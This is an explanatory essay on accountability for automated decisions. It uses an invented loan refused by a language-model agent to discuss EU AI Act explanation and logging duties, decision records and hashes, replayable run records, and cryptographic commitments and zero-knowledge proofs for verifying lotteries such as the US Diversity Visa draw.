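# Accounting for algorithmic decisions: tracing, explaining, replicating and justifying what a non-deterministic system decided

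## What it means to account for an automated decision

Algorithmic accountability means that people and organisations that use computers to make decisions must answer for those decisions to someone entitled to question them. Lenders, employers and public agencies use automated systems to grant or refuse loans, jobs and benefits. Many of these systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer had written. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, mentions online lenders that considered how fast a borrower scrolled through their website and whether the borrower used capital letters correctly, because both correlated with creditworthiness. An applicant rejected by such a system can hardly guess why.

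According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), the term "algorithmic accountability" became common with a paper in which Nicholas Diakopoulos discussed how journalists might investigate algorithms that affect people's lives. Much of the debate since then has concerned opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system arrives at its output. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, considers this focus too narrow, since accountability also needs people who answer, people who question them, and norms that both sides recognise. Someone who has lost a loan or a benefit may want more than to see how the system works. They can ask for a record of how the decision was made, an explanation of it, a chance to have it repeated, or reasons to accept it. An organisation may be able to meet one of these requests but not another.

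### An obligation owed to someone

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces its history from 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Now authorities answer to citizens. Because the word had also become a loose term of praise, close to "good governance", Bovens proposed a narrow definition that makes it possible to check whether accountability exists in a given case. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. For automated decisions, "account-giver" is a clearer name than "actor", since the software also acts but gives no account. The forum can be a single person, a court, an auditor or a parliament.

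Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" in his definition of accountability because ombudsmen, who investigate complaints, often have no power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress. But consequences must be possible, or the account-giver is only providing information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because no particular person or body has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes. A lender that describes its scoring system on its website has not yet accounted for any decision in this sense.

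Work on algorithms has largely adopted this definition, according to a survey by Maranke Wieringa that *Designing Accountable Systems* reports. In Binns's version, A is accountable to B for conduct C if A must justify C to B and may face a sanction if B finds the justification inadequate. In his example, a bank's credit scoring system automatically denies a loan. The customer demands a justification, the bank describes how its system works and why it suits the purpose, and the customer accepts or rejects the answer. If the customer rejects it, the bank might have to hand the case to a human or face a penalty.

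Johnson sees a weakness in Bovens's focus on settled practices, in which both sides believe that the account-giver owes an answer. Suppose residents demand to know which chemicals a factory releases into their water, and the company replies that no law obliges it to tell them. It would be odd to conclude that the company is not accountable simply because it disagrees. Johnson argues that such demands can help create the missing shared belief, so a dispute over whether anyone owes an account may be a sign that accountability is developing.

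Legislation has settled part of that dispute for credit decisions in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has given people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output and they consider the effect adverse. Assessing creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Mahale (2026) shows in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the right covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not how the system produced its output.

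The account-giver has to be a person or an organisation. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) argues that responsibility requires an autonomous, voluntary and conscious agent, which an algorithm is not. It divides the humans into decision-makers, who use the tool, and analysts, who design it, and observes that some matters are neglected because each group believes the other is handling them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that any scheme should specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party may be the one best placed to explain, even if someone else's fault caused the harm. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, has adopted the principle, quoted by Johnson, that institutions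 should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use even where they cannot explain in detail how the results arise. The AI Act likewise places the duty of Article 86 on the organisation that uses the system. Mahale notes that the provider, who built the system and has the best access to its internals, has no duty under that article.

### A refused loan

The following invented case illustrates these roles. A lender uses an agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, fetching documents and calling other software. Another company hosts the model on its own servers, and the lender sends requests to it over the internet. An applicant earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,230 a month on existing debts, which is 41% of income. The lender's limit is 40%, or €1,200, but this is a guideline that the agent weighs with the rest of the file. The agent refuses the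 application, and six months later the applicant disputes the refusal.

If the 40% threshold were a fixed rule, anyone could confirm by arithmetic that the refusal followed from it, and only the rule itself would be open to dispute. Because it is a guideline, the excess of €30 a month does not by itself determine the decision. The agent may have lent to somebody else at 41%, and it might have lent to this applicant on another run.

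The lender is the account-giver, and the applicant is the first forum. An ombudsman or a court may become the forum if the two cannot agree. The conduct in question is both the refusal and the lender's choice to let an agent decide such cases.

The delay makes the decision harder to account for. By now the hosting company may have replaced the model, the lender may have reworded the agent's instructions, and the log of the original run may no longer exist. The AI Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, and according to Mahale, the duty to produce them does not apply to systems of this class until 2 December 2027.

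### Four levels of account

A decision is traceable when an outsider can reconstruct from the record which inputs, versions, steps and people produced it. For the refused loan, this means the application as the agent received it, the version of the model, the instructions in force that day, each document the agent fetched, its output at each step, and the name of any employee who approved the result. The decision record is everything the lender keeps about this one refusal, as distinct from a general description of the system. Mahale finds that the AI Act will require providers to describe how the components of a system feed into one another, but that no provision requires a record of how they did so on a particular occasion.

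An explanation is an account of what led to the decision, in terms that the person who receives it can understand. "Your debts take up 41% of your income, our guideline is 40%, and nothing else in your file made up for the difference" would qualify, but it might be untrue. The agent may have reacted to a gap in the applicant's employment history, and the letter may cite the debt ratio only because it sounds like a more acceptable reason. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the output.

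A decision is replicable if another party can repeat the procedure and reach the same decision for the same reasons. If the lender reruns the file and the agent refuses again, but this time because of the employment gap, the decision has not been replicated. The strictest form of replication is exact replay, in which the rerun gives an identical output at every step. *Improving Accountability in Recommender Systems Research Through Reproducibility* (2021) warns that people often confuse reproducibility with replicability, so a forum that hears a lender call its decisions "reproducible" should find out whether the lender means identical text, the same reasons or only the same verdict.

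Justification concerns whether anyone ought to accept the decision, or the use of the procedure behind it. Here the lender would have to defend the 40% guideline and the practice of letting an agent depart from it. Binns lists what a bank could offer: where its data came from, its modelling assumptions, its error rates in both directions, the reasonableness of its thresholds, and any measures against discrimination. Offering these reasons does not by itself justify the decision, because the applicant may reject the standards they rely on. Binns notes that a bank could in principle cite the past success of machine learning, the scientific rigour of its test or divine providence, and a customer might be sceptical of any of them. Always deferring to the bank's standards would make the exercise a formality, while always deferring to the customer's would let a single objector defeat even an accurate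 and careful system. How to choose between standards is a problem for theories of justification.

### Different answers to the same question

Each level is easier to reach when a system treats the same file the same way every time. Bellenguez and colleagues state the traditional expectation that an algorithm must recommend the same result for the same input conditions. A non-deterministic system does not meet this expectation, because it can give different outputs for what its user sees as the same input. The definition refers to what the user sees because much can change that the user does not see.

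Some of the variation is deliberate, because a language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw. Some arises because the hosting company's computers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can alter the arithmetic just enough to change a word. Some also arises over time, as the host updates the model, the lender edits the instructions or the system learns from the cases it handles.

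These sources of variation call for different remedies. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, may still not reproduce the same text, because according to Mahale exact replay is limited by how the model is served rather than by control of the seed. Change over time requires tracking the system's parts. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) notes that such a system's behaviour depends on the model version, the instructions, the sources it consults and the tools it may call, among other things, and that each can change while the program code stays the same. If an organisation holds all of them fixed, Azarang expects ordinary software records to suffice. A lender that rents its model may be unable to hold them fixed, or even to know whether they have changed. Azarang cites a study of nine model providers and seven hosting services, none of which published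 information that would let an outsider verify which model it was serving.

In 2018 the French Constitutional Council ruled that an administration may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the person in charge (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*). The ruling covers public bodies in France and would not bind a private lender. It also addresses only change through learning, so it would not prohibit an agent that uses a frozen model but samples each word at random.

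### Published gradings

There is no agreed way to order these levels. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) finds that policy documents use different words for the same idea and the same word for different ideas. It proposes an order that starts with transparency (information is available), followed by interpretability (people can understand it), explainability (the operator conveys it to a particular audience) and reviewability (outsiders choose what to inspect). Accountability comes last because it makes the others enforceable. Other papers order the levels by different principles.

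The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission in 2019, accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model gave a particular output. The group wrote that other measures may be required in such cases, including traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. Kirat and colleagues interpret this to mean that traceability could serve as a minimum when a full explanation is not possible.

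IEEE 7001, a technical standard from an international engineering association, includes a scale for measuring transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers loan recommendation systems as well as robots and vehicles. The scale runs from 0 to 5, with separate ratings for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether a system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. A care robot that gave its user a simple answer to "why did you do that?" would provide useful transparency, and one that could answer "what would you do if I fell down?" would provide more. The final version keeps five levels for each category, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.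 The draft has no separate group for the people a system makes decisions about, so a loan applicant has to be treated as a user or a bystander.

Two 2026 works deal with agents. Azarang separates provenance (where a thing came from), traceability (how things relate to one another) and justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time permitted a step, in this case the release of a system into use), and remarks that only a test of justifiability can have a negative result. Azarang does not address individual decisions. Mahale specifies what the record of a single run must contain for anyone to establish which component caused the outcome.

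| Grading | What it orders | Steps | Application to the refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, as Kirat and colleagues read it | Ways of making a decision understandable | Explanation; where that is impossible, traceability and related measures | Traceability is the least the lender should offer |
| IEEE 7001, as Winfield and colleagues describe the draft | Transparency of a system to one group of people | 0 to 5, for each of five groups | The same agent can score high for investigators and low for users |
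| Azarang | Evidence for releasing a system | Provenance, traceability, justifiability | Concerns the agent's release, not the refusal |
| Mahale | Contents of the record of one run | Requirements that the record must meet | Determines whether anyone can say which step led to the refusal |

Traceability ranks differently in each of these schemes. The expert group treats it as a fallback for when explanation fails. Mahale's version requires more than the explanation that Article 86 guarantees, since an applicant can learn the main elements of a decision without anybody knowing which retrieval or tool call was decisive. The meaning of explanation also varies. Kirat and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which retrace every step the algorithm performed, from logical ones, which give the reason for each step, and argumentative ones, which give the ultimate reasons for the output.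 Their descriptive explanation is a log file that mostly only programmers can read, and many other authors would call it a trace. A lender's claim to have reached a certain level therefore means little unless the lender names the scheme and the audience.

### Whether the levels build on one another

A decision can be justified even when it cannot be replicated or explained by reasons specific to the person affected, so the four levels do not have to be met in order. Suppose a city has 100 subsidised flats and 300 households with equally strong claims, and allots the flats by public draw. The city cannot give a losing household a reason specific to it, because nothing about its income or children made the difference. A second draw would almost certainly produce a different list of winners. The household still has good reason to accept the result if the claims really were equal, the city announced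 the method beforehand and the draw was honest. Kirat and colleagues give a related case, a vote, as an example of an argumentative explanation. The result depends on the ballots and the rule for counting them, so an adequate explanation has to include both.

The lender could use this defence only if it showed that lending and refusing were equally defensible for a file at 41%, and admitted that chance had decided between them. If it had told the applicant that it would assess the application on its merits, deciding by chance would break that promise.

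A decision can also be replicable and easy to understand without being justified. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), which Kirat and colleagues recount, an employer required a high-school diploma and intelligence tests for promotion to better-paid jobs. Anyone applying those conditions to the same employee twice would have reached the same answer, and employees could easily understand them. The US Supreme Court still held the practice unlawful, because it kept African-American employees out and was not tied to job performance. Turning the lender's guideline into a rigid cut-off would likewise make every refusal replicable, but it would not settle whether €30 a month marks any real difference in risk.

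A justified procedure can also produce an unjustified decision. Suppose the file listed a debt of €200 a month that the applicant had already paid off. The true ratio would then be about 34%, well inside the guideline, and the refusal would be wrong even if the lender's general policy was sound.

The one dependence that remains from the staircase is on records. The lender can write an intelligible explanation without them, but nobody can then check whether it is faithful. Nobody can repeat a decision without knowing the inputs and versions that went into it, or discover the paid-off debt unless the lender kept the figures that the agent used. Even the city with its lottery needs evidence that the draw was honest. Williams and colleagues treat traceability as spanning their sequence of concepts rather than as part of it, because each concept needs documentation for proof. When the applicant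 complains after six months, how well the lender can account for the refusal depends largely on what it recorded that day and still has.

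## Keeping a record from which the decision can be traced

Ordinary software logs are rarely enough to trace a single decision, because engineers design them to find crashes and delays. For the refused loan, such a log might show that the agent ran for eleven seconds on 14 September 2026 and called the model twice. An ombudsman would still not know which credit report the agent read, what instructions it had that day, or whether an employee looked at the result. The lender has to record these details while the agent runs, because some may change later, as when the credit bureau updates its report.

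### The record of one refusal

A decision record for the invented case could look like this:

| Entry | What it holds for the refused loan | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application as the agent received it, with the income of €3,000 a month and the employment history | Whether the agent worked from the figures the applicant submitted |
| Model version | The host's name for the model and the version it reported that day | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
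| Instructions | The full text given to the agent | Whether 40% was a guideline or a fixed limit |
| Retrieved documents | The lending policy as it read on 14 September | Which wording of the policy applied |
| Tool results | The credit bureau's list of debts, €1,230 a month, with the time of the query; the calculator's result, 41% | Whether an error began at the bureau or at the lender |
| Settings | The temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and the tools the agent may call | How much variation to expect between runs |
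| Steps | (1) The model plans its work; (2) the agent fetches the credit report; (3) it fetches the policy; (4) it calculates the ratio from step 2; (5) the model recommends refusal, using steps 1 to 4; (6) a fixed program issues the refusal | What each step depended on |
| Random draws | The number from which each model call derived its random choices | Whether a different result on a rerun could be due to chance |
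| Approval | The employee's name, the time, what the screen displayed and any change the employee made | Whether a human considered the case |

The record needs to link each step to the step whose output it used, because the order of the steps alone can mislead. Suppose the agent fetched the new credit report at step 2 but calculated the ratio at step 4 from an older debt figure in its memory. The steps would appear in the same order as if it had used the new report, and only the link from step 4 to its source would reveal the mistake.

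A single timestamp may also not be enough. In *Generated Context versus Governed State*, Pissarra and Souza (2026) propose recording four times for each piece of evidence in a patient's medical record: when the event happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it and when the system first took it into account. The paper is a design proposal without test results and comes from a company that builds such records, but the distinction is useful in lending too. The file still listed the €200 debt after the applicant had paid it off, say on 20 August. If the bureau entered the repayment on 16 September, the agent could not have learned of it from the bureau two days earlier. If the bureau entered it on 5 September and the agent worked from a copy that the lender had stored in August, the error was the lender's. Pissarra and Souza also require every correction to be a new entry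 linked to the old one. A lender that replaced the debt figure instead would erase the number that led to the refusal.

The approval entry can easily describe a review that never happened. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, stress that records must capture what was done, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedure. A manual that assigns an employee to review every refusal is not evidence that anyone reviewed a particular refusal.

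Some research software already routinely keeps parts of such a record. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems. For every run, the tool writes a file with the model, the temperature, the seed, the software version and the exact command that started the run. It also adds a line for each call to the model, with the time, the length of the text and any error.

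### Labels and fingerprints

A label such as "lending agent, version 12" can stay the same while the system it names changes. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from the content itself. Changing one character of the instructions gives a different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. If the lender stored the hash of its instructions on 14 September, the applicant's expert can calculate the hash of the text the lender hands over and check whether the two match.

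Labels and fingerprints in the same record can conflict. Azarang describes an organisation where every fingerprint in the release file was correct, but the name of the release had been wrong twelve times in a row. Azarang also cites research which found that, on the largest public registry of models, 40.87% of changes to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) appeared in neither its name nor its documentation.

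In August 2026 Azarang published a survey of what 47 platforms record, based on their documentation. Twenty, such as GitHub Actions, build and release software, and 27, such as Amazon Bedrock, serve models or run agents. By default, none recorded a fingerprint of the full configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings. Two offered a partial fingerprint as an option. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms kept fixed version labels for most or all of the configuration.

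Some of these labels specify less of the system than they seem to. An agent revision on Google's Vertex AI cannot be changed, but it contains the addresses of stored files, not the files themselves. On Vercel, a team can change which model answers requests without changing the deployment's identity. A lender on such a platform could truthfully report that "version 12" handled both the original application and a rerun, even though the two runs used different models.

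The survey graded each platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades, and both times found no platform with a full fingerprint by default. This result concerns documented defaults, and a lender can do better. It can calculate fingerprints for its instructions, policy, tool definitions and settings because it holds all of these, but for a model on another company's servers it has only the host's label.

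The lender also has to decide what a fingerprint should cover. If it covered everything, moving the agent from a test server to a live one would change the fingerprint even though nothing relevant to lending had changed. Azarang therefore separates parts that must match, such as the instructions and the model, from parts that may differ, such as the name of the environment. Matching fingerprints do not guarantee the same behaviour, since something outside the record may have changed. They also do not prove that the configuration on file is the one that ran, which requires separate proof of execution.

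### From an ordered record to a replayable one

Mahale grades records by what an investigator can do with them. The lowest level, L0, consists of technical documentation and whatever logs the provider chooses to keep. At L1, an investigator can recover the steps in order. At L2, the investigator can go back to one step, change its result and rerun what follows with the original random draws. At L3, the findings can withstand a challenge from a hostile reader. Each level includes the ones below it, and requirements R1 to R12 define the upper three.

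| Level | Requirement | Application to the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1: a run number, a position for each step and a link to the step it drew on | Step 4 used the credit report from step 2 |
| L1 | R2: the type of each step | Step 2 is a tool call, step 5 a model call |
| L1 | R3: all inputs and outputs, or their hashes with the content still retrievable | The full credit report and the model's full replies |
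| L1 | R4: a fixed, versioned rule, with no model in it, that produces the final decision | A short program turns the recommendation into a refusal |
| L2 | R5: random draws that depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition | Step 5 can use the same draws again |
| L2 | R6: the probabilities from which the model drew its words, or a sufficient summary | How close the model came to writing "approve" |
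| L2 | R7: the exact model, software and hardware, and whether the mix of requests on the server can affect the result | Details that only the host has |
| L2 | R8: the side effects of each tool | Reading the policy is harmless, sending a refusal letter is not |
| L2 | R9: the outside data that each tool read, and when | The bureau's entries at the time of the query |
| L3 | R10: the run record kept as long as the technical documentation | Ten years |
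| L3 | R11: one party responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds which part | The lender's and the host's logs carry the same run number |
| L3 | R12: effects recorded as positive or negative, and any ratio of effects reported with the number of cases where it was undefined | A document that both helped and harmed the applicant shows both effects |

The step from L1 to L2 matters most because an ordered record cannot show which step changed the outcome. At L1 the ombudsman can see that the agent read about both the debts and the employment gap before it refused the loan. To find out whether the debts were decisive, someone could replace the 41% at step 4 with 39% and let the agent continue. If it then approved the loan, the lower ratio might be the reason, but so might new random draws at step 5. They would need the original draws to tell which. Mahale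 proved for a simple artificial example that when later steps use new random draws, a step with no influence receives exactly the same score as the decisive one.

Recording the draws requires some planning. Many programs take their random numbers in sequence from a single generator, so an extra model call early in a run shifts every number that follows. Under R5, the program instead calculates the number for step 5 from the run, step and repetition numbers, so an extra call elsewhere doesn't change it. Engineers can include this in the system's design with no extra work, but they can't add it to a finished run. Mahale therefore considers R5 the most important requirement to adopt early.

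Two of the other L2 requirements prevent a rerun from misleading or doing harm. By March 2027 the bureau will have removed the paid-off debt, so a rerun that queried the bureau again would use a different file (R9). A rerun also should not send the applicant a second refusal letter, and the record has to mention any step the investigators skipped for this reason (R8).

A lender that rents its model can probably reach L1 on its own. It needs the host's cooperation to reach L2, because the host makes the random draws and knows the probabilities and the hardware. The lender could demand this information in its contract or run a model on its own machines.

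None of the specification's twelve requirements covers the employee who approved the refusal, so a record could satisfy all of them and still not show whether a human had considered the case. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale derived it from the needs of causal analysis rather than from experience with real systems. A record that meets the specification makes it possible to attribute the refusal to a step, but that attribution may be wrong.

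### Records of purchase and design

Even a complete record of the run cannot show why the lender set its guideline at 40% or allowed an agent to handle applications near it. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues that accountability requires records of how people created a system as well as how it operated. His opening example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a program crashed because a number was too large for its new format. A flight log can show this, but not why a program meant to keep the rocket balanced on the ground was still running in flight. The developers had left it on in case of a brief delay to the launch, and the inquiry found that they had not fully analysed or understood this choice.

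*Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. The lender's record of 14 September would cover only how the system worked.

Cobbe and colleagues call their framework for the rest reviewability. It divides automated decision-making into four stages and is used to identify, at each one, who may have to account to whom and which records they would need. Commissioning covers the purpose of the system, the assessment of its risks and the purchase of its parts. At this stage the lender would file its contract with the host and its reasons for using an agent. Model building covers data, training and testing. The lender did not train the model, but it should have tested how the agent treats files at 39%, 40% and 41%. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, so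 it includes the record of the refusal. Investigation covers audits and disclosures, including earlier complaints about similar refusals.

The framework borrows its method from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. A public body must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can check much of this from the choice of factors, the training data and the inputs, without understanding how the model works. They do not suggest that private firms must meet public-law standards. The check is weaker for an agent built on a language model than for a scoring formula with a fixed list of factors. A reviewer can see from the record that the agent received the employment history, but not how much the gap counted.

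The lender also receives data from other organisations and may pass it on to others. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording this whole chain, from the inputs of a decision to its later effects. They observe that organisations usually lose track of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. If the lender reported the refusal to a database that other lenders consult, correcting the paid-off debt in its own file would not help the applicant elsewhere, so the lender would also need to know where the refusal had gone.

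### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it sets no minimum content for the logs of a credit-scoring system. According to Mahale, the Act's only list of required entries applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For credit scoring, the logs have to help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. A provider could meet these requirements without recording which document or step led to a particular refusal.

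A technical standard could supply the missing detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for a logging standard, but its request requires only that the standard cover the elements of Article 12. Mahale calls this circular, because the Act leaves the detail to the standard and the request refers back to the Act. A draft standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and could still set more specific requirements.

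The Act also requires the description of a system to be kept far longer than the record of its operation. As Mahale reports, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years under Article 18. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and users to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. Providers that are financial institutions meet this duty under existing financial record-keeping rules. Under Article 21, a competent authority can obtain the logs on request, but not details that the provider chose not to record.

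None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the relevant sections of Chapter III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not postpone the right to an explanation under Article 86, so until December 2027 an applicant can demand an explanation even though the AI Act does not require anyone to keep the logs needed to support it.

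Some lenders may remain exempt after that date. The amended Article 111 covers high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduced its agent in 2026 might never have to meet the logging rules, and the outcome of a dispute could depend on whether a new model version counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so someone refused a benefit will eventually have firmer protection than someone refused a loan.

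### How records fail

Gaps in a record can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Azarang describes an organisation that approved the release of an AI system based on fourteen evidence records. The field for identifying the tested system was empty in all of them, and none of the organisation's own checks detected this. On one platform in the survey, the most complete log of who deployed what is off by default, and nobody can later fill in the period before a customer turns it on.

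Overwriting does similar damage. Another system in the survey stores only the name of the last person to edit an entry. If a clerk later corrects a spelling mistake, the clerk's name replaces that of the person who made the original change, and an investigator could blame the wrong employee.

In other cases the record exists but belongs to a supplier. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and claimed intellectual property in it. They advise organisations to secure the power to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. The lender would have to negotiate that power before signing with the host, since it has little leverage once a dispute begins.

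Evidence can also be hard to check because it is kept apart from the claim it supports. Azarang examined 15 public software projects that use tools to link each released file to the process that built it. Seven published only source code on their release pages, so an outsider could not check the link there. Of the seven projects that allowed a full check, five had done what they declared.

A record can be accurate and accessible but too general for anyone to trace a particular decision from it. A diagram showing that the agent consults a credit bureau, a policy and a calculator applies equally to every applicant, so it cannot show that on 14 September the bureau still listed a debt that one applicant had paid off.

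The lender can find most of these faults by choosing a few old refusals and asking someone who was not involved to reconstruct them from the records alone. That person should be able to produce the exact text the model received, say where each figure came from and name the employee who approved the result. The record is incomplete if they have to ask the engineers for any of this.

### Privacy and storage

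A record good enough to trace the refusal contains the applicant's debts, income and employment history, and perhaps the model's comments on them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could expose people, that law enforcement may take an interest in such files, and that recording everything can leave a reviewer with too much material to find what matters. They recommend keeping information that is relevant to a likely review, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use it, and logging who opens the records.

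Storing hashes instead of text reduces the exposure, and Tetteh and colleagues' tool does this by default. A hash can confirm that a document is the original, but nobody can recover the document from it. If the lender kept only the hash of the credit report and the bureau had since changed its entries, nobody could tell from the hash which debts the agent had seen. For this reason, Mahale accepts hashes only if the content remains retrievable. Hashes also protect short entries poorly, because anyone who has the hash of a monthly income can hash every plausible income until one matches.

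Some entries need far more storage than others. Run numbers, step types and version details take up almost no space, while documents and tool results grow with the number of applications. Mahale identifies the model's probabilities (R6) as the item that needs the most storage. If a model chooses among 100,000 possible pieces of text and writes 500 of them, a full record contains 50 million probabilities. At two bytes each, they take up 100 megabytes, for a reply whose text takes up a few kilobytes. Leaving them out makes a later analysis less precise but still possible, so a lender that needs to save money could reasonably drop them before any documents.

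Keeping run records for ten years, as R10 requires, may conflict with data protection law, which limits how long organisations may hold personal data. Mahale raises this problem without resolving it. One compromise would be to keep the full record encrypted until the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed, then delete the content and keep only the hashes. The lender could then still confirm that the applicant's copy was genuine, but could no longer reconstruct the refusal.

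## Proving that the stated procedure was followed

Even a complete decision record cannot show that the lender ran its agent only once. Suppose the agent refuses this applicant's file in three runs out of ten. A lender that wanted to refuse could run the agent until it got a refusal, and would have an 83% chance of getting one within five runs. It could then present the record of that run, in which every entry would be accurate, and not mention the runs that ended in approval.

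Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a way to rule out this kind of manipulation. Their goal is procedural regularity, which means that an institution applies the same rule to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person. This requires that:

- the same rule produced every decision;
- the institution fixed the rule before it knew whom it would be deciding about;
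- anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision;
- no interested party controls the random inputs.

Publishing the program would not be enough to prove that the stated procedure was followed. Readers cannot tell whether the published code is the code that ran, and a program that draws random numbers gives a new result each time. Publication can also defeat the purpose of a rule, as when tax cheats learn which signs of fraud the tax authority looks for.

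### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To make a cryptographic commitment, an institution combines a file with a long random number, called the opening key, and publishes a hash of the two. The hash hides the file and stops the institution from swapping it later. Once the institution reveals the file and the key, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Unlike a plain hash, a commitment also protects short entries such as a monthly income, because nobody can test guesses without the key.

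An institution can publish a meaningless string as a commitment and never be able to open it, and opening a genuine commitment reveals everything inside. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both weaknesses. Suppose a lender publishes commitment A to its rule, B to an applicant's file and C to the decision. The proof shows anyone who checks it that the rule in A, applied to the file in B, gives the decision in C, and it reveals nothing else about the rule, the file or the decision.

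In one common design, the prover writes out every intermediate value of the calculation in a redundant code, so that a single false value would change much of the encoding, and then commits to the encoding. Random numbers drawn after the commitment determine the few places the prover has to open. A false calculation will almost certainly fail at one of them. The prover also mixes in random values before committing, so the opened places reveal nothing about the data.

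### Choosing 3 of 10 applicants

Suppose a city has three flats for ten applicants with equal claims, numbered 1 to 10. There are 120 possible sets of three winners. The city lists the sets in order, from {1, 2, 3} to {8, 9, 10}, and needs a random number from 1 to 120 to pick a set.

Without a commitment, an official who wants applicant 9 to win can keep drawing numbers on a computer until one makes 9 a winner. Since 36 of the 120 sets contain 9, this takes three or four attempts on average. Getting three particular friends selected takes about 120 attempts, which a computer can make in less than a second. Nobody can show that the published result is improper, because an honest draw could also have produced it.

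A simplified version of Kroll and colleagues' scheme would work like this:

1. The city closes the list of applicants. It publishes commitments to the numbered list, to the program that picks the winners, and to a secret number between 1 and 120, in this case 47.
2. At a public event, someone draws a second number between 1 and 120 from a drum. It is 85.
3. The program adds the two numbers and subtracts 120 if the sum is higher than that. Here 47 + 85 = 132, which leaves 12.
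4. The twelfth set on the list is 1, 3 and 7, so these applicants get the flats.
5. The city publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed list, the committed secret number and the public 85, gave this result.

The official would have preferred set 14, which is applicants 1, 3 and 9. That would require a secret number of 49, but the published commitment opens only to 47. Swapping the names of applicants 7 and 9 after the draw would also fail, because the city has committed to the list. Choosing the secret number strategically in advance would not help, because the public number still makes all 120 sets equally likely. Without the public number, the official could have tried secret numbers until one favoured applicant 9, then committed to it.

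The secret number protects against a rigged drum. Kroll and colleagues mention that someone could put some ping-pong balls in a freezer and then pick out the cold ones. That person still couldn't predict the winners without knowing that the secret number was 47. Only someone who knew the secret number and controlled the drum could rig the result.

The official could still cheat in two ways. The first is to claim to have lost the opening key after seeing an unwelcome result. The city has to decide in advance how to handle this, because simply repeating the draw would give the official another attempt. The second is to add invented applicants before the list closes and give any flats they win to friends. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving that no extra entries exist is technically difficult, and point to research on verifiable elections for methods.

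### Visas and airport searches

The United States awards 50,000 permanent resident visas each year through the Diversity Visa Lottery. The State Department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and accepts people from the top of each list. In the 2012 lottery, it first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect that the government favours its friends. That suspicion can endanger the winners, since people in their home countries may take a visa as evidence of secret cooperation with US agencies.

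Rerunning the program could not settle these suspicions. According to Kroll and colleagues, the program appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. The department also could not publish the list of entrants, because many do not want others to know they applied. Under the proposed redesign, the department would publish commitments to its program and to the applications in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It would combine its own secret number with one from a public ceremony or from independent organisations, and prove that the program, applications and combined number produced the announced results. An auditor would still have to read the program to confirm that it implements the statute.

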